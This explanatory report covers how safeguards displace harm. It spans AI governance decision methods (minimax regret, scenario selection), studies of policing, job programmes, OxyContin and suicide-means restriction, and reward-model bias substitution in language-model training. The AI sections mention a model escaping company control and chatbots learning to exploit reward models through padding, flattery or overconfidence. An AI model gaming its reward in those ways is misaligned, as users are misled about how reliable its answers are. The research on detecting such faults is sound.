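The most detailed proposal is in Max Reddel's series for AI governance researchers, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*. The second article, *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), suggests simulating governments, AI companies and users as separate agents that follow their own rules and respond to each other. This could represent displacement better than a fixed dk, since simulated users could look for another service when one refuses them.

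Reddel would first look for the futures in which current policy does badly. A search algorithm would then find good combinations of policies for each of those futures and retest them in tens of thousands of other futures. It would keep the combinations that could not improve on one metric without getting worse on another, and the people affected would choose among them. Reddel also warns against building on standard economic models of climate change, which assume perfect foresight and markets in equilibrium. These would be strange assumptions for a sudden advance in AI.

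*Rebooting AI Governance* describes its own examples, on fairness and existential risk, as a very rough and preliminary attempt. Reddel didn't run a model, so we can't tell whether the method would favour any particular policy. The hard part would be specifying how companies and users respond to a rule. If the simulated users rarely switch services, the simulation will show little displacement of risk, however many futures it includes.

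Mengesha applies the same reasoning to the safety policies of AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said in advance which dangerous abilities would make them tighten their safeguards. Mengesha thinks these policies work well inside each company but don't prepare for failures that extend beyond it. For example, a cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory, or a model might escape a company's control without becoming any more capable.

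Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans for a shared list of scenarios. A reviewer could then spot cases where two organisations each expect the other to act. The registry would test plans against many futures without a computer model, but only if the plans are honest. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out. The proposal includes no simulation or results.

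Other work makes similar recommendations without comparing specific safeguards. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible crisis over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early and adjust quickly as conditions change.

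Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates regret for a regulator that must fix how a leading AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, before knowing how well safety research works. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the division an informed regulator would have chosen. The regulator may not delay progress or reduce services to customers by more than a set amount. Gan considers 13 possibilities, including that safety research is unproductive, that its results don't carry over to stronger models, and that it also makes models more capable.

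In the ten possibilities in which safety research doesn't also make models more capable, regret was never above 0.28 percentage points, so the regulator could choose almost as well without knowing which of them was true. In the other three, the greatest regret was 5.9 points at Gan's main limit on lost services, when customers could use all the computing power that capability research no longer needed at the end. Finding out whether safety research also makes models more capable would have reduced this regret to zero, while finding out whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it. A regulator that could fund only one study would therefore gain more from studying the first question.

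A policy with a small regret can still be dangerous. In one of the 13 possibilities, the danger continues after AI has overtaken the best human experts, and the chosen division leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. Its regret is low because the other divisions would hardly have done better. The probabilities also come from an assumed scenario, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company continues at full speed. Gan tested a short list of possibilities and didn't search for the conditions in which a policy fails, so this is an application of minimax regret but not of Robust Decision Making.

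Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* comes close to an info-gap analysis, though it doesn't use the term. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no advance in capability by more than a year. In Gan's scenario, keeping both promises requires enough safety research to halve the risk from the final model almost six times. If safety research is as productive as estimated, that would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to it, and the regulator has 30 months. The regulator could therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as estimated.

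### Who chooses the futures?

An analyst can get almost any answer by choosing which futures to leave out. Without the high-displacement future, the strict rule's greatest regret falls from 41.8 to 2.6, and the rule becomes the best option. A company that prefers the strict rule could get that result by dismissing high displacement as far-fetched, without mentioning probabilities.

Adding scenarios doesn't automatically solve this, because only the extreme ones determine the greatest regret. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner has to set two quantities, such as how many hosts to cover and how strict to be, at most three scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner studies. They conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up with an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

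Analysts can at least make this choice visible. They can let opponents of an option add futures, then remove each future in turn and report which removals change the answer. In the loss table, the weaker rule stays ahead if either future other than high displacement is removed. Analysts can also check how extreme high displacement must be to decide the result. With everything else unchanged, the weaker rule has the smallest maximum regret as long as the strict rule's dk under high displacement is above about 0.68. People who thought 1.2 was absurd might still find 0.7 plausible. Analysts cannot test futures that nobody has imagined, which is a good reason to keep a safeguard easy to change.

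### Adding an option can change the ranking

Regret also depends on the list of options. Suppose someone proposes a ban on public image generators that would stop 95% of the activity and cost 18. Its loss would be 18.5 in the mild future, 23 in the severe future without displacement, and 146.5 with high displacement, where dk would be 1.3.

The ban's greatest regret is 69.5, so the government wouldn't choose it. But because the ban would do so well without displacement, it raises the weaker rule's greatest regret from 13.5 to 44.5. The strict rule's greatest regret stays at 41.8, so the strict rule is now the best choice, even though neither rule has changed. A company that wanted the strict rule could have proposed the ban to get this result, and Anderson and Zachary warn that bidders for public projects could do the same. Comparing options two at a time doesn't solve the problem, since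 a government might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A defender of minimax regret can answer that the ban shows the government could prevent far more harm in one future than anyone had realised, so the weaker rule now misses a bigger opportunity. Decision theorists have also derived minimax regret from sets of reasonable-looking axioms, although these weaken the requirement that the choice be independent of other options.

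This is a fair answer if the ban is a real possibility, but not if its sponsor knows that no legislature would pass it. A government that uses regret should therefore list only options it could adopt, and fix that list before calculating anything. It should also check whether removing a losing option changes the winner. Comparing all three criteria also helps, because adding an option doesn't change the expected loss or the worst loss of the existing ones.

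### Do probabilities return through the back door?

Someone who chooses the weaker rule is acting as if the mild future were not too likely, because the rule would waste money if that future were certain. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as if they had assigned a probability to every future. Minimax regret violates such axioms, so a critic can say that people who use it are either irrational or hiding their probabilities.

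Assumptions about probability are especially hard to notice when analysts count the futures in which an option fails. "The strict rule fails in four futures out of 20" sounds like a 20% chance of failure, but the share depends on which values the analysts put in the grid. If they had included more values of harm below 40, the share would have been lower.

One reply is that people often know the range of possible values without knowing how likely each one is. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2019) makes this argument about a regulator that must control a company's prices without knowing the company's costs or how much its customers value the product. Finding the range is much easier than estimating the probabilities. If the regulator knew the probabilities, it would not need a separate regret criterion, because minimising expected regret leads to the same choice as minimising expected loss.

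The advisers can also bring in probabilities at the end, once they know which ones matter. Agreeing that the mild future is less than 65% likely is easier than agreeing on its exact probability. An adviser who can't judge even that has still learned that the decision depends on whether the probability is below 65%.

Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners state only what they agree on, such as that an extreme scenario is less likely than an ordinary one. The planners then consider every set of probabilities consistent with those statements and choose the option that does best under the least favourable set.

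Suppose the advisers agree that the mild future is at least 60% likely and that, if the harm is severe, high displacement is no more likely than none. The greatest expected regret is then 18.4 for waiting, 11.6 for the weaker rule and 9.9 for the strict rule, so they should choose the strict rule. If they can agree only that the mild future is at least 40% likely, the weaker rule is better, with a greatest expected regret of 12.2, compared with 13.6 for the strict rule.

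## How have other fields measured displaced harm, and how much did they find?

Researchers in criminology, economics and public health have tried for decades to measure something close to dk, the share of the stopped activity that moves elsewhere, multiplied by its relative harm there. In some cases the harm elsewhere cancelled the whole benefit, and in others nearby places also became safer.

### Why an ordinary comparison misleads

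Suppose a city introduces a rule in one district and compares that district with a similar one that has no rule. Some of the harmful activity moves from the first district to the second.

| | Harm before | Harm after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with the rule | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Comparison district | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Total | 200 | 190 | −10 |

Evaluators often use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison district from the change where the rule applies. The comparison district stands for what would have happened without the rule. Here the result is −20 − 10 = −30, so the rule seems to have prevented 30 units of harm when the total fell by only 10. The 10 units that moved to the comparison district should reduce the estimated benefit, but the subtraction adds them to it, so the estimate is too high by twice the amount that moved.

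The method assumes that without the rule, harm would have changed by the same amount in both districts. It also assumes that the rule in one district has no effect on the other, which statisticians call "no interference". Displacement violates the second assumption even if the first is true. Choosing the districts at random doesn't solve this, because it makes them similar beforehand but doesn't stop anyone from moving between them afterwards.

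Interference can also make a rule look worse than it is. If the rule had also reduced harm in the comparison district, from 100 to 95, the estimated reduction would be 15, while the total reduction would be 25.

A larger comparison group only partly helps. If the 10 units had spread evenly over ten comparison districts, harm in each would have risen by one, and the estimate would be −21. That is almost exactly right for the district with the rule but badly wrong as an estimate of the rule's total effect. To measure displacement, evaluators need to look separately at the places where harm might have gone and at places that neither the rule nor the displaced harm could reach.

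### Crime hot spots: zones around the target

Crime is concentrated in a few places. In Bogotá, Colombia, 2% of the streets accounted for all the murders and a quarter of the other reported crimes between 2012 and 2015. Many police forces therefore send extra patrols to such "hot spots", but critics have long objected that offenders will just move around the corner.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American organisation that publishes guides for police, credits the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson with a way to check whether crime has moved. The evaluator draws two zones around the target area. The inner one is a buffer, where displaced crime would probably turn up, and the outer one is the control area, which should be far enough away that the extra policing doesn't affect it.

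Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure for this design called the weighted displacement quotient. It divides the change in the buffer by the change in the target, after expressing both as a proportion of crime in the control area:

quotient = (buffer after / control after − buffer before / control before) ÷ (target after / control after − target before / control before)

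Suppose crimes fall from 200 to 120 in the target area and rise from 100 to 120 in the buffer, while the control area stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08, so the quotient is −0.25. Displacement cancelled a quarter of the benefit, which corresponds to a dk of 0.25 if every crime is equally harmful. A quotient below −1 would mean that displacement outweighed the benefit. A positive quotient would mean that crime also fell in the buffer, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

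The control area matters because crime might have changed without the extra policing. If crime there had fallen from 1,000 to 900, we would have expected 180 crimes in the target and 90 in the buffer. The target would then have had 60 fewer crimes than expected and the buffer 30 more, giving a quotient of −0.5.

In *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, Bowers and Johnson add that an evaluator can blame a scheme for displacement only if crime fell in the target area. This is sensible, since a scheme that didn't prevent any crime couldn't have displaced it. They used the quotient on British burglary schemes and found that when burglary fell in the target area, it was more likely to fall nearby too than to move there.

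This result was encouraging, but looking only at successful schemes may have favoured it. If the police happened to arrest a prolific burglar who worked in both areas, burglary would fall in both the target and the buffer, and this would appear in the quotient as a benefit of the scheme. The quotient also doesn't account for chance. If crimes occur independently, a rise from 100 to 120 in a buffer is only about 1.3 times the typical random variation, so it could easily happen without any displacement.

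Pooling many studies reduces the role of chance. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies, 51 of them from the United States, in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*. They could calculate an effect on the surrounding area for 40 tests of hot spots policing. The effect leaned towards diffusion (less crime nearby) in 29 tests and towards displacement (more crime nearby) in 11. Only one test, of foot patrols in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement, though the patrols still prevented more violent crime than they moved.

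On average, crime fell by 0.132 standard deviations in the hot spots and by 0.086 in the areas around them. Both effects are small by the usual convention, though Braga and Weisburd (2020) question what policymakers should conclude from effects measured in standard deviations. We can't convert these averages directly into numbers of crimes, so we can't add them to get a net effect.

The review provides good evidence that crime doesn't inevitably move to nearby streets. It provides weaker evidence that crime doesn't move at all, because most of the studies looked only at the immediate surroundings, often one or two blocks. Nearly half of the tests didn't measure displacement.

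### The Bogotá experiment

Most hot spots studies were also too small to detect modest displacement. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) report in *Place-based interventions at scale* that the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. They worked with the city of Bogotá on a much larger experiment. They randomly chose 756 of 1,919 streets with relatively high crime to receive an extra 77 minutes of patrol time a day, almost double the usual amount, for eight months in 2016. They also chose 201 streets for better municipal services, such as rubbish collection and street lighting, and 75 of these received the extra patrols too.

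The researchers didn't know how far crime might move, so they divided the untreated streets into zones within 250 metres of a treated street, 250 to 500 metres away, and further away. They wrote down in advance the rule for deciding which zones counted as affected. Crime was similar in the two outer zones, so they combined those zones into a control group and looked for displacement within 250 metres.

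Their best estimate is that the extra patrols and services prevented about 101 reported crimes on the treated streets and added about 914 nearby, for a net increase of about 813, or 2% of the city's reported crime. Extra patrols added only about 0.017 crimes to each nearby street over the eight months, too few for any resident to notice, but there were more than 52,000 such streets.

None of these totals is statistically significant. The 90% confidence interval for the net effect, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 583 fewer crimes to 1,720 more. The Bogotá results therefore don't prove that hot spots policing increases crime, but they do rule out a citywide fall of more than 2% to 3%. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) put that limit at 2% in the published version.

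The experiment also shows how easily an evaluator could exaggerate displacement. Hot spots are close together, so in a dense part of the city almost every street ends up within 250 metres of a treated one, whichever hot spots are randomly chosen for treatment. Thousands of streets then behave like a few dozen clusters, and standard methods make the results look far more certain than they are. Blattman and colleagues simulated the random draw thousands of times and found that displacement from patrols as large as they had measured would appear by chance about 11% of the time. Without this correction and others for the layout of the streets, displacement looked much larger and highly significant.

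The patrols could also have changed how many crimes people reported. Victims reported only about 27% of crimes other than murder, so a small change in their willingness to go to the police could have outweighed the patrols' effect on crime. In a survey of about 24,000 residents, people on treated streets were no more likely than others to say they would report a crime.

Within that total, property crime rose by about 990 incidents and violent crime fell by about 177, including about 60 fewer murders and sexual assaults. The difference between these changes is significant at the 10% level, although neither change is significant by itself. If the estimates are right, the policy failed by a simple count of crimes but may have succeeded if crimes are weighted by severity. Braga and colleagues object that the experiment grouped some robberies, which are violent, with property crime, so the difference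 deserves some caution.

### Job-search help in France: varying the share who get it

Displacement can occur even if nobody moves or changes their behaviour to avoid a rule. In 2007, the French government began paying private agencies to help graduates who had been out of work for at least six months find work. If one of these graduates gets a job that another applicant would otherwise have got, the programme has helped the graduate at the other applicant's expense.

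An ordinary randomised trial would miss this because it compares people who were offered help with people who were not, and the two groups compete for the same jobs. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) randomised twice. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which job seekers in each area would get the offer.

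This produced two comparison groups. The first was people who were not offered help but lived in areas where others were offered it, and who might have lost jobs to those people. The second was people in the 0% areas, where no one was offered help. They could not have lost jobs in this way, as long as few job seekers looked for work across area boundaries. The difference between the two groups measures displacement.

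After eight months, job seekers who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than job seekers in the same areas who had not. But those not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas with no programme. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from the comparison group doing worse, and the true gain from being offered help was only about 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

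Only about a third of the people offered help took it up, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who did. For every 1,000 participants, 36 found a stable job because of the programme. The same areas had about 2,300 other eligible job seekers for every 1,000 participants, and 48 of them missed out on a stable job as a result. An evaluator who ignored displacement would have credited the programme with 57 jobs per 1,000 participants. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs too seriously, because the data are also compatible with no net effect.

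Displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of social policies, reports that in the most competitive job markets, people in programme areas who were not offered help were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have stable work than similar people in areas without the programme. Crépon and colleagues found no significant displacement in other areas. After a year, the people who had been offered help were no more likely to have a job than the rest.

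If displacement grows with the number of people helped, it should have been worse in the 75% areas than in the 25% areas. Crépon and colleagues couldn't detect such a difference, even though their experiment was large. But the contrast between these areas was small, because eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young job seekers on average. Moving from 25% to 75% therefore changed the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than 10 points.

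It also left out most of the people who might have been harmed. A graduate could have taken a job from someone with less education or someone who had been unemployed for only two months, and neither would have been in the data. If many such people lost out, the programme did more harm than estimated.

### OxyContin: comparing states by exposure

Sometimes a change happens everywhere at once, leaving no untouched area to use as a control. In August 2010, the maker of the prescription painkiller OxyContin replaced it across the United States with a version that was harder to crush. Many people who misused the drug had crushed the pills to snort or inject them.

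In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), Alpert, Powell and Pacula compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the manufacturer reformulated the pill in August 2010. States with little misuse had few people who might switch to heroin. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the most earlier misuse, and only after the reformulation.

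The researchers found that OxyContin misuse fell more in the highly exposed states, but heroin deaths also rose more there. They estimated that the new pill could explain as much as 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths over the next few years. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt reported in 2012 that, among people in treatment who had misused both versions of the pill, 66% said in interviews that they had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

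*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) concluded that each prescription-opioid death the reformulated pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death. If only deaths are counted, dk in the net-effect formula was about 1.

The balance may have become worse later. Powell and Pacula followed the states for longer and reported in 2021 that overdose deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, also rose more in the exposed states. They think the new pill enlarged the illegal market, which then developed far beyond replacing one drug with another. This is harder to establish than the initial shift to heroin because more other things change over a longer period. For example, fentanyl reached some regional drug markets years before others, and a state might have had both an early supply of fentanyl and a history of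 OxyContin misuse for unrelated reasons.

Comparing states by exposure can't reveal an effect that was the same in every state. If heroin dealers expanded across the country because of the new pill, the comparison would miss that part of the harm. It would also miss a benefit that was equal everywhere, such as fewer teenagers becoming addicted because the pills were less appealing.

### Access to means of suicide: counting every method

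The best-known evidence that people prevented from using one method of suicide will not necessarily use another, though people often assume they will, comes from Britain. Household gas there used to contain enough carbon monoxide to kill. During the 1960s and early 1970s, suppliers gradually replaced it with gas that contained almost none. They did this mainly for economic reasons, not in response to a change in suicides, which makes the effect easier to evaluate.

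*The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) describes the results for England and Wales. An evaluator can look for displacement by comparing suicides by the restricted method with suicides by all other methods.

| Suicides in England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| All other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
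| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

Even if the whole increase in other methods was displacement, it offset only about 14% of the fall in deaths from gas. The true figure could be lower, because suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time and other methods might have become more common anyway. It could also be higher if doctors became better at saving people who overdosed, because some people may have switched methods and survived, and the table would not include them.

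Researchers can also look for displacement by following people instead of counting deaths. The psychologist Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom police or bystanders had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. He reported in 1978 that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, which shows that the crisis passed for most of them. These people may have been more ambivalent than those whom nobody managed to stop, so the figure doesn't show how many deaths a barrier would prevent.

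Results differ between places and can change with time. In 2003, Toronto put a barrier on a bridge where about nine people a year had died by jumping. Sinyor and Levitt reported in 2010 that deaths at the bridge had stopped but deaths by jumping across the city had stayed at about 56 a year, which looked like complete displacement. In 2017, with 11 years of data from after the barrier, Sinyor and other colleagues found that deaths at the city's bridges had fallen, with no lasting increase at the other bridges. Sinyor and Levitt could not have distinguished a real benefit from none with much confidence in the first study, because a change of nine deaths a year is hard to detect in a fluctuating total of about 56.

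### Why the results differ

The four cases are easier to compare if we divide the harm that appeared elsewhere by the harm prevented where the measure applied. This ratio is another estimate of dk.

| Case | Prevented | Appeared elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household gas, England and Wales | 2,345 deaths | at most 324 deaths, if nothing else changed | 0.14 |
| OxyContin, early years | 1 death | 1 death | 1 |
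| Job-search help in France, per 1,000 participants | 36 people gained a job | 48 people missed out on one | 1.3 |
| Patrols and services in Bogotá | 101 crimes | 914 crimes | 9 |

The ratio would be negative for most of the American hot spots studies, because crime nearby also fell. The ratio for Bogotá is the least reliable because it divides one uncertain estimate by another that might be zero, so the true value could be anything from a net benefit to a serious net harm.

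Much of the difference between OxyContin and gas is due to how similar the nearest substitute was and how long the motive lasted. Heroin acts on the body much as OxyContin does, and someone who is addicted wants the drug again the next day. A suicidal crisis may pass within hours or days. A person whose usual method is gone needs time to find another, and may find the alternatives more frightening or painful.

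Motive may also explain why property crime rose in Bogotá while violent crime fell. The mayor's office estimated that 81% of the city's murders in 2015 resulted from fights. If a passing patrol prevents a fight, the people involved are unlikely to start another elsewhere, but a thief who sees the patrol still wants money and may steal on another street. Blattman and colleagues cite similar evidence from Mexico, where the motive for drug trafficking is strong and lasting, and trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when the authorities cracked down.

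People are less likely to move when moving is hard, even if they have a strong motive. In Jersey City, researchers observed and interviewed offenders after the police cracked down on one area known for prostitution and another known for drug dealing. The offenders had not moved into the surrounding streets. A dealer who moves has to find new customers and may have to fight whoever already sells there. Drunk drivers in an Indian experiment could avoid police checkpoints just by taking another road, and did. Even so, according to Braga and colleagues, night-time accidents fell by 17%, so easy avoidance doesn't always cancel the benefit.

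None of this explains the French result, where the people who lost out had no reason to move and nothing to avoid. They were displaced because employers were slow to create jobs for the extra applicants. When the number of places is nearly fixed, helping one person get a place must take one from someone else, whatever anyone's motive.

Someone choosing a safeguard can't apply a ratio from one of these cases to another field, but they can ask the same questions about the activity they want to stop: what the nearest substitute is, how long people will keep wanting the activity, how difficult or expensive it is to switch, and whether people are competing for something scarce. If the answers resemble the OxyContin case, it would be reckless to assume that dk is close to zero. If they resemble the gas case, a claim that people will always find another way needs strong evidence.

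### Harm that nobody was looking for

All of these designs require evaluators to decide in advance where displaced harm might go. In Bogotá, the evaluators measured reported crime on nearby streets. A thief who took a bus to a shopping district across the city would have added to crime in the control group, making the patrols look more effective and the displacement look smaller. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises evaluators to look further away when there is a logical reason to, for example when street prostitution might move to an existing market in another part of town.

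Looking for a different type of harm is harder. OxyContin is the clearest example. Measuring only how many people misused the drug would have made the new pill look like a success, and counting deaths from all opioids would have shown no benefit. Neither measure would have revealed the rise in hepatitis C, a liver infection that spreads when people share needles. Powell, Alpert and Pacula looked for it in *A Transitioning Epidemic* (2019) because people who switched from pills to heroin were more likely to inject. After 2010, the infection rate rose by 222% in states where OxyContin misuse had been above the median and by 75% in the others.

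They found this because they knew enough about heroin to guess where the harm would appear, and because health authorities were already recording infections in every state. Without those records, nobody could have reconstructed the earlier rate. An evaluator who can't predict the type of harm can at least collect broad measures before a policy begins, such as all deaths instead of deaths from one drug, and talk to the people the policy affects. But a small effect is easily lost in a large total, as in Toronto.

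Harm can also be of the expected type but spread too thinly to find. If all 101 crimes prevented in Bogotá had moved and spread evenly across the city's other 135,000 streets, each street would have had about 0.0007 extra crimes. Blattman and colleagues ran one of the biggest experiments of its kind, but they could not distinguish an effect more than 20 times that size from zero. Braga and colleagues quote the earlier criminologists Barr and Pease, who thought that "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue" of whether displacement is complete.

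That is too pessimistic for the gas case, where nearly all the displaced harm would have appeared in one national count of deaths. But it is a good reason for caution about reports of "no evidence of displacement". Such a report is informative only if the evaluator states how much displacement the study could have detected, and in which places and types of harm. A study of 30 hot spots that found no displacement within two blocks may not rule out the possibility that the policy had no net benefit.

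## Can fixing one fault in an AI model create another?

In the OxyContin case, harm moved because people changed their behavior. Something similar can happen in an AI model even if people keep using it the same way, because training the model to stop doing one thing can make it do more of something else.

### Training against a learned score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate one. They show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. Then they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. Finally, they train the chatbot to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, which is the version they started with.

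The score only estimates quality, and it can be systematically wrong. If people often preferred longer answers because those were more complete, the reward model may give extra points to any long answer, and the chatbot learns to pad its answers. Reward models can also give extra points to answers that sound confident or flatter the user.

A developer who notices the padding can subtract points for length. But the chatbot still earns points for other features, so training may now push it towards those instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Reward Bias Substitution* and worked out when tests can detect it.

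### An example with two features

Suppose that length and stated confidence each have a variance of 1 across the reference model's answers, and that their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedging. The score gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, although neither makes an answer better. In the simplest version of Lamparth and colleagues' mathematics, training shifts the average of each feature by the covariances multiplied by the weights:

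shift in length = 1 × (weight on length) − 0.5 × (weight on confidence)

shift in confidence = −0.5 × (weight on length) + 1 × (weight on confidence)

With the original weights, length shifts by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and confidence by −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the developer sees padding but no overconfidence. The developer then removes the weight on length. Length now shifts by −0.25 and confidence by 0.5, so the padding is gone but the chatbot has become overconfident.

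The weight on confidence was 0.5 all along. It had no visible effect before because the reward for length favoured long, hedged answers, which lowered confidence by the same amount.

A different correlation would have given a different result:

| Correlation between length and confidence | Shifts before the fix (length, confidence) | Shifts after the fix (length, confidence) | Effect of the fix on confidence |
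|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75, 0 | −0.25, 0.5 | Rises by 0.5 |
| 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.25, 1 | 0.25, 0.5 | Falls by 0.5 |

In the bottom row, fixing one fault also reduces the other, much as extra policing sometimes reduced crime on nearby streets. A developer therefore can't tell whether a fix will move a fault elsewhere without knowing how the features are related. Removing both weights would stop both shifts, unless the score also rewards a third feature that nobody has noticed.

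### What happened when researchers penalised length

Lamparth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. They trained it with a widely available reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. Training depends partly on chance, so they used four random seeds at each penalty, for a total of 12 runs.

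They then asked the model 1,000 general-knowledge questions from a test called TriviaQA. It had to answer in its own words and state the probability that it was right. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from another test, MMLU.

| Measure | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
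| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty worked as intended, but a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed its side effects. With a penalty of 8, the model was right 41% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged 84%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused these effects.

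The estimated fall in accuracy is large but imprecise. With a penalty of 8, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance.

The cause of the damage is less certain than the damage itself. Lamparth and colleagues think that the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers and that the length penalty removed the hedging that had kept confidence down. They didn't directly test whether training had come to rely more on confidence, and confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15. The penalty may have made the model worse at answering factual questions for some other reason, while its stated confidence stayed about the same. This would be just as bad for users, but a developer would need to fix it differently.

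They also tested for sycophancy by measuring how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, and found no significant change. Their other evidence did link sycophancy to length. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal dispute, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. This suggests that a length penalty might encourage flattery, but a correlation can't show whether it does, so the effect has to be tested directly.

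### Why a fixed test can miss a relocated fault

Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes of a fix by comparing a model trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether any undesirable feature changed besides the one the developer targeted.

| True quality | Other undesirable features stay the same | Another undesirable feature changes |
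|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful fix | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the result with a penalty of 8 as harmful substitution. Any change in another feature counts as contamination, even an improvement, so some "contaminated" successes may be better than clean ones. The same method might also succeed with one set of answers and fail with another, because the developer uses the answers to estimate how much the score depends on length, and a different estimate would change the correction.

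Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, called an audit set, for example by testing whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no calculation based only on an audit set can always tell a successful fix from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This is true even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

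The proof uses an example with three features: length, confidence and real quality. The score gives each a weight of 1, and the fix removes the weight on length. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set. The developer then uses the score to train four reference models whose answers have different correlations between the features. The table reverses one sign in the original proof so that confidence rises. The last two numbers in each row are the changes caused by the fix.

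| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, the score and the fix are the same in every row, so every test on the audit set gives the same result. The outcomes differ because of correlations in the reference models' answers, which the audit set doesn't contain. Adding more questions of the same kind or measuring more features in them would not help.

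The theorem applies only when the audit set differs from the reference model's own answers. A tester who used those answers instead could in principle predict the effect of training by giving more weight to higher-scoring answers. But the prediction becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

The theorem also doesn't show how often fixed tests mislead people. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models of varying accuracy. The models' ranking on a standard fixed test correlated at 0.61 to 0.75 with their ranking by performance in use. A fixed test is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models, but passing one is weak evidence that a particular fault has gone.

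A second theorem shows that testers can always tell the outcomes apart if they measure true quality and every other undesirable feature in the answers of both trained models. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the theorem is mainly useful as a guide to what developers should measure. True quality is hard to measure, which is why developers needed a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues used accuracy on TriviaQA as a substitute.

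Measuring "every other undesirable feature" is harder still, because testers can only track features someone has thought of. Wang and colleagues (2026) separately audited the reward model used in the length experiment and found that it gave extra points for triple spaces between words and for invented quotations attributed to a named official, neither of which the length experiment tracked. Averages can also hide a change. If half of a model's answers became overconfident and the other half too hesitant, its average confidence might stay the same.

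### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind, and none reported the evidence needed to show that a fix had succeeded without moving the fault. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although in two of those the fall emerged only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 found that the trained model had improved but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the trained model's true quality.

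Many of the 30 fixes may have succeeded, and a fix with side effects is still an improvement. But none of the works measured confidence in the trained model, even though confidence is one of the features a length correction is most likely to change.

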